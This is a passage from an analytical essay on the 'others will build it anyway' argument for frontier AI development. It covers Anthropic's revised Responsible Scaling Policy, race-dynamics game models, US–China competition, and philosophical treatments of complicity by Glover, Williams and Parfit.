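Anthropic gave up its pledge because it predicted that less careful developers would press on and that it would lose its influence if it paused. The first prediction is plausible, but the second is harder to judge because no leading company has ever paused for long on safety grounds, and such a pause might attract more attention than many reports would.

Part of what replaced the pledge follows the argument from inevitability quite closely. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This means it will wait when the arrival premise is false. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Both commitments depend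 on evidence about competitors, but companies seldom know what their rivals are developing. Anthropic has not promised to wait in the many situations that fall between these two cases.

The February version defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of past AI progress into one year. METR estimated in October that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company may be getting close to the point where these commitments apply.

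### Karnofsky, GovAI and Mowshowitz

Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the rewriting. He argues that a lone pause would probably achieve nothing. Some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity, and in the current political climate the public would think Anthropic deluded.

His most interesting reason is that a company may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can show anyone else that the model is dangerous. He calls this the grey zone. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help people build biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that pauses in the grey zone is asking rivals and governments to act on a danger it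 can't demonstrate.

Karnofsky also thought the old pledge was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a pause lasting years, because nobody knows how to protect model weights from a determined state without slowing everything else down. This gave staff a strong incentive to find that no model had crossed it. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. He accepts that pausing alone might be right one day, but he objects to promising it in advance.

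Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because they had never thought a pause likely. But they also thought a pause would have been a credible warning, unlike a report saying that risks are high, and that other companies might weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

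In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that it is better to abandon a promise openly than to break it quietly later, but he objects that people had relied on this one. Oliver Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Employees had used the policy to answer critics, and it had helped with recruitment. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should still answer for having made it.

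Mowshowitz also points to a change that Anthropic's explanation tends to obscure. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards once a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, when its own models would add little danger, whereas under the third it may cross the threshold first. He fears that the existence of worse companies will become an excuse for almost anything, and that others will be less willing to try cooperation if a respected company declares it hopeless.

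Karnofsky's point about the grey zone is a good reason not to promise a pause at a fixed threshold, but a weaker reason to move ahead of everybody else, because a company that does so can't yet blame its rivals for the risk.

### Did the careful companies speed up the others?

The independence premise requires that OpenAI and Anthropic did not hasten what they feared. There is a fair amount of evidence that they did.

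In 2019, members of Anthropic's future founding team worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. They then led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. *Core views* presents this history as a reason to expect rapid progress. But publishing those results also showed every other developer how to follow, a point EleutherAI made about the GPT-3 paper.

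OpenAI's effect on Google is easier to see. OpenAI's founders had not wanted Google to be first, but Google was largely keeping its conversational models from the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced a competitor, Bard, the following February.

Anthropic was more restrained at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between it and public models had narrowed. According to Mowshowitz, many people came to believe that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, and some made career decisions on that basis. By early 2026 its models were clearly at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and describes a tension that Anthropic has tried to manage for six years.

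Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy each other's good practices. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has influenced other companies and lawmakers. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and say that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's own models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

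The influence has limits, though. By Karnofsky's own account, regulation has not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. The main thing that has spread is the duty to have a policy and publish it. Inventing the idea also did not require building frontier models, since Karnofsky worked it out with the testers at METR, but a leading company's example probably helped persuade the other companies.

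Nobody has measured the two effects on a common scale. The acceleration may be months or years, and the safety practices may prevent a great deal of harm or very little. Amodei believes Anthropic's record validates the strategy, but he would have to know both quantities to be sure.

### How a race wears away safety

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a simple model of competition between AI developers that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could develop transformative AI without precautions. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions take time, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, including the losers.

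Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.6, each company knows the other's capability, and the leader wins ties. Winning safely is worth 1. The outcome depends on how much each company would value a safe win by the other. The table shows the safest pair of choices in which neither company would gain by changing only its own.

| Value of the other company's safe win | Follower's safety | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
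|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the follower thinks a safe win by the leader is as bad as a disaster. It has nothing to lose, so it takes no precautions and scores 0.6. The leader can still win only if its safety level is no higher than 0.2.

In the second row, the follower can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win. It could win instead by cutting its own safety slightly below 0.2, but it would then expect slightly less than 0.2, so it has no reason to cut that far. The leader can therefore be more careful.

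Distrust is therefore dangerous in itself, since each company's capability is the same in every row and only their opinion of each other changes. A narrow lead is dangerous too. If the companies were equally capable, each would keep taking fewer precautions than the other until neither took any, unless it valued the other's safe win as highly as its own. If a third company with a capability of 0.7 joined the two in the first row because it distrusted them both, the leader's margin would shrink to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90%.

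The model leaves out the effects Amodei is counting on, because its companies cannot share safety research, attract staff by being careful or lose customers by being reckless. In the model, more safety also always means slower development, although a more reliable AI system may sell better. The model shows what a careful newcomer has to overcome to leave the world safer than it was before.

### Races that begin because people expect them

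Companies can race to build advanced AI even when racing isn't in their interest. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, compares advanced AI to the Trojan horse on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet. In her analogy, several cities are racing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse may hold treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' haste is no evidence of which.

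Supporters of racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject that description. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if a badly made system would endanger its own builder, the sides may rank the outcomes differently. In the next table, higher numbers are better for us. The two kinds of game determine the order of the numbers but not their sizes.

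| Game | Our choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Shared danger | Be careful | 4 | 1 |
| Shared danger | Race | 3 | 2 |

In the second game, with these numbers, racing is better only if we think the rival is more than 50% likely to race. If both sides expect this of each other, both race, both forecasts come true, and each gets 2 when it could have had 4. Someone who looked only at their behaviour would mistake the game for a prisoner's dilemma.

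Companies may build a dangerous capability because others will, even when the danger is very large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a big advantage and a catastrophe would harm everyone, and finds that players deploy early however large the catastrophe is. They do so because they believe the rival will not wait. A player who is sure of this expects to suffer any catastrophe either way, so its size hardly affects the choice.

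Karnofsky would say that this belief is correct for at least some companies. If he is right, only a rule imposed from outside would make those companies careful, whatever reassurance Anthropic gave them. But he doesn't name them, and companies can influence this belief. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and leaders of some of the other largest AI companies joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

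Statements like these are easy to make. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. That is more useful, because a rival who can verify that Anthropic has slowed down has less reason to fear being left behind. But this step doesn't slow development by itself, and Amodei's other two steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then between governments, depend on other people.

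### If China will build it otherwise

The national version of the argument is about a hostile state rather than a reckless company. In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In November he still held that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gave this as one reason that stopping or pausing was infeasible and undesirable.

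There is good evidence that China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does. In February 2025 the Chinese technology company Alibaba named AGI as its main goal and announced plans to spend about $53 billion on computing and AI over three years. The best open Chinese models are only months behind the best American models at hacking.

It is less clear that China would reach AGI just as soon if the United States slowed down. Some Chinese progress probably comes from distilling American models, and chip restrictions hold Chinese developers back. The Chinese government's priorities also seem to differ from those of AGI companies. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services, and aims for over 70% adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027. The plan does not resemble a crash programme to reach AGI before the Americans, though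 a government can pursue both aims, and Chinese companies can attempt AGI without a national plan.

The US and China have also cooperated to some extent. When the White House hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, it took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline wouldn't limit anyone's research, but these steps suggest that the two governments haven't given up on coordinating.

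Even if China is certain to build advanced AI, the United States doesn't have to go as fast as it can. A country with a five-month lead could spend three months on safety and still be first. Amodei wants more time than that, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the measured lead, so the United States could take the time and stay ahead only if China slowed down too, either by agreement or because it had fewer chips and less access to American models. Amodei therefore wants both talks with China and firm export controls. The controls may undermine the talks, since a government that thinks its rival is trying to hold it back permanently has less reason to trust an offer to slow down together.

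Amodei's change of emphasis during 2026 shows that the premise about China does little to settle how fast companies should build AI. In both January and November, he believed that authoritarian states would build powerful AI if they could. In January he stressed speed as well as care, but by November he was proposing legal speed limits.

### If somebody else would do it anyway

The claim that a capability will emerge anyway can be an argument about consequences, but people also use it to excuse themselves for building it. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that the company should not stop when others were going ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem".

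The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who justifies taking a job developing weapons by saying that somebody else would otherwise do it. Glover separated two claims that people tend to confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that the whole harm will happen without me.

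Glover answers the claim about small contributions with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that we should count a tiny harm as a fraction of the total and not as zero. By the same reasoning, an AI company responsible for a twentieth of a large risk can't treat its share as zero.

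The claim about replacement is harder to answer. If somebody else would do exactly the same thing at the same time, abstaining prevents no harm, and Glover thought that a person who judges acts by their results has to take this seriously. But the match is seldom exact, because the replacement may be slower or less able. A refusal may also encourage others to refuse, while each person who uses the excuse makes it more respectable for the next.

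Other philosophers object that results are not all that matters. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can have a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with more enthusiasm. Williams objected to treating the answer as obvious, as though George's convictions were just one more item to add to the total, but he did not say that taking the job must be wrong. Glover was wary of refusals made mainly to avoid personal involvement in wrongdoing, since other people may suffer as a result.

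In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but Parfit holds that each still acts wrongly because together they kill someone. Similarly, each of several AI companies may be right that stopping alone would change little, while together they create nearly all of the danger.

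None of these replies shows that a careful person must refuse to take part. Taking part may be the best choice available if it makes a bad outcome less likely. But a company that defends itself this way can't consistently claim that its participation makes no difference. Anthropic was founded on the argument that its presence changes what the whole industry does. If it has enough influence to improve its rivals' safety practices, it probably also has enough to speed up their research, and Amodei admits that it does.

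The excuse that others will build it anyway also works better for employees than for founders. A scientist who accepts an existing job takes a place that somebody else would have filled, and when Rotblat left Los Alamos the work went on without him. Altman and Musk in 2015, and Anthropic's founders in 2021, added competitors that would not otherwise have existed.

If the companies are jointly responsible, each has a reason to seek a rule that would bind them all, and that reason is strongest for a company that cites the others to explain why it can't stop. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to promote such rules than its own reasoning required. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November go much further, and include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.
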